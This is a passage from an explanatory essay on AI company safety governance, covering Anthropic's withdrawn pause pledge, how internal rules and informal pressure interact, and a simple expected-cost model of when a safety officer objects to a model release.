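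Karnofsky also writes that after Anthropic published a report on these safeguards, colleagues often responded to proposals to weaken a filter by pointing out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report. He helped run the policy, so he has an interest in its success, and he admits he is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort. But he gives a specific account of how a rule can work without a fine or a regulator.

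The filters were expensive, but stopping development would have cost far more. An internal rule may therefore bind a company up to a certain cost, like the informal promise in the $100 million relationship example. If so, the sceptic is wrong about cheap and moderately expensive rules but could still be right about the most expensive ones.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause was potentially the most expensive promise an AI company had made. In September 2023, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It withdrew the general pledge on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains the company's reasons and weighs the change.

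Anthropic turned some of its former requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Its main reason was that the level of risk depends on every leading developer. If one careful company stops development while the others continue, it falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research, and less responsible companies take the lead.

It also argued that the pledge encouraged bad reasoning. Declaring that a model had reached a high capability threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so staff had a reason to argue that it had not. An officer who hides a fault to avoid a penalty has a similar motive, though here the penalty would have fallen on the whole company.

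Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders thought models were reasonably likely to reach the company's next thresholds within two years, and that staff generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by foreign governments at that point. He saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either on its own.

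The pledge had never been absolute. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund report that many people nevertheless believed the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some of those people now trust its commitments less. That loss of trust is an informal punishment, and Anthropic could lose recruits and allies over it even though no court or regulator was involved.

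Williams and Freund thought Anthropic would probably not have paused anyway. In their view, the company could have paused and fallen behind, used the footnote and argued that its own models added little to the risk, or dropped the pledge and explained why. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports and published goals.

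The argument for honesty is persuasive, but accepting it means accepting much of the sceptic's case. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so nobody broke a rule. The people the pledge was meant to restrain changed it before it could force them to do something they thought unwise. An officer who had planned to cite the pledge in a future dispute had nobody outside the company to appeal to.

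Some internal commitments would be much easier to keep. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could guarantee minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals, or require the board's approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. If the minimum were set for each year, employees could see within twelve months whether the company had met it, which would avoid the main weakness of OpenAI's promise about computing power.

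Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, nine months after it withdrew the pledge, so a company can pause without a rule that requires it. However, Anthropic's leaders chose when to start the pause and can choose when to end it. A binding rule would matter most if they disagreed with the safety officer about either decision.

### Whether anybody enforces the rules now

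In 2023 almost nobody outside a company enforced its safety rules. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to intervene, but the November crisis showed how little it could do against Altman, Microsoft and the staff together. A company that broke its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment.

The claim that informal accountability defeats formal rules is too strong for 2026, because California can now fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has asked for delays, and METR can publish what it finds inside Anthropic.

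Voluntary rules helped bring about the legal ones. Williams and Freund note that eleven other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that these became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators can more easily require a practice that companies already follow, because the companies can't plausibly claim it is impossible. A safety officer who helped write a voluntary rule in 2023 may have helped create a legal duty three years later, even if the chief executive ignored the rule in the meantime.

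Large gaps remain, since a company can rewrite the framework that the state enforces, and most outside enforcement happens after a release. The sceptic can therefore still make a narrower claim, that the chief executive will probably prevail over the officer when a rule is very costly to follow and outsiders can neither stop its repeal nor act before the release.

### How rules and informal pressure work together

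Internal rules could have an effect even if all four premises were true. A rule that fails to bind the chief executive may still influence what everybody else does, for instance by giving them a record to use later. If the company's policy requires a written answer to every objection, the chief executive has to state on Sunday why the hole in the filter is acceptable. That document might not stop Monday's release, but a director, a court or a journalist could read it afterwards, and a chief executive who expects this may answer more carefully or change their mind.

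A rule also gives employees a common standard. Suppose ten engineers are uneasy about the filter, and each will complain only if at least four others do. Without a rule, each may assume that the rest think the filter is good enough, and stay silent. If the company has promised not to release a model with a known hole in its filter, each knows that the others have the same grounds to complain. A clear rule can therefore strengthen informal pressure, although it cannot help much if the engineers all want the launch.

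Poppo and Zenger (2002) concluded that formal and informal governance reinforce each other. *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* reports their survey of companies that bought information services. Managers who had more customised contracts also tended to rely more on trust and cooperation, and the two together helped improve the results of the exchange. Many people believe instead that formal rules and personal trust replace each other, since a detailed contract can signal distrust and lead the other side to do only what the contract requires.

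Good managers might both write better contracts and be easier to trust, which would explain part of that pattern. The survey also covered companies buying services from each other. A buyer can switch suppliers, while a safety officer who distrusts the chief executive has to find another job. Later work on technology projects, *Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms*, likewise rejects the idea that partners who expect to work together again will generally use informal arrangements instead of formal ones. How far they do so depends on the circumstances. So the research gives some reason to hope that a written rule and a strong safety culture will support each other at an AI company, but doesn't establish that they will.

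Informal pressure has led to formal changes at OpenAI. The company dropped its restrictions on departing employees after Kokotajlo's refusal and the press coverage that followed. It formed its Safety and Security Committee eleven days after Leike publicly criticised it, though it may already have been planning to. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, several of them anonymous, signed an open letter asking for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report risks to boards and regulators. California's law now requires large developers to provide some of what the signatories asked for.

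The employees who signed the letter in November 2023 used the same power to restore a chief executive whom the board had dismissed. Informal pressure depends on what employees believe and stand to gain, so a board can't assume that employees will push for caution. The board can make that more likely by giving staff evidence before they have to choose between a familiar leader and directors they hardly know.

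### When an officer will object

The officer in the Thursday case has to guess whether the board will support an objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer loses 10 points by objecting if the chief executive overrules them, and nothing if the board supports them. The 10 points represent a worse relationship with colleagues and a smaller chance of promotion. If the officer stays silent, they have a 2 per cent chance of being blamed and losing 100 points, so their expected loss is 2 points.

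If *p* is the chance that the board supports the objection, then

expected cost of objecting = 10 × (1 − *p*)

If the chance of support is 20 per cent, an officer loses 8 by objecting and 2 by staying silent, so an officer who considers only these losses stays silent. If the chance is 90 per cent, the officer loses only 1 by objecting, and so objects. The officer objects whenever the chance of support is above 80 per cent.

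A rule that requires the directors to hear every written objection before a release could raise *p*, the chance of support, from 20 to 90 per cent. The rule would work by changing what the officer expects. The directors might rarely have to overrule anyone, because a chief executive who knew that the officer would object could have the filter repaired before Thursday. But a rule that raised *p* only to 60 per cent would make the board considerably more helpful without producing any more objections, since objecting would still leave the officer worse off by 4.

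If the company has to keep every test result for five years, an officer who stays silent about a hole is easier to blame later. Suppose this raises the chance of blame from 2 to 10 per cent. The expected loss from silence is then 10, so the officer does better to object if there is any chance that the board will help. But the officer may also start objecting to harmless releases, just to have a memo on file.

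An officer who cares about the people a model could harm can accept a lower chance of support, but the board's behaviour still matters. An officer who has seen the board fail to help a colleague will probably lower their estimate of *p*, regardless of the written rule.

Directors can raise that estimate by telling staff each time they support an objection. The delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested could have encouraged an officer there to object, but only if the officer had heard about them.
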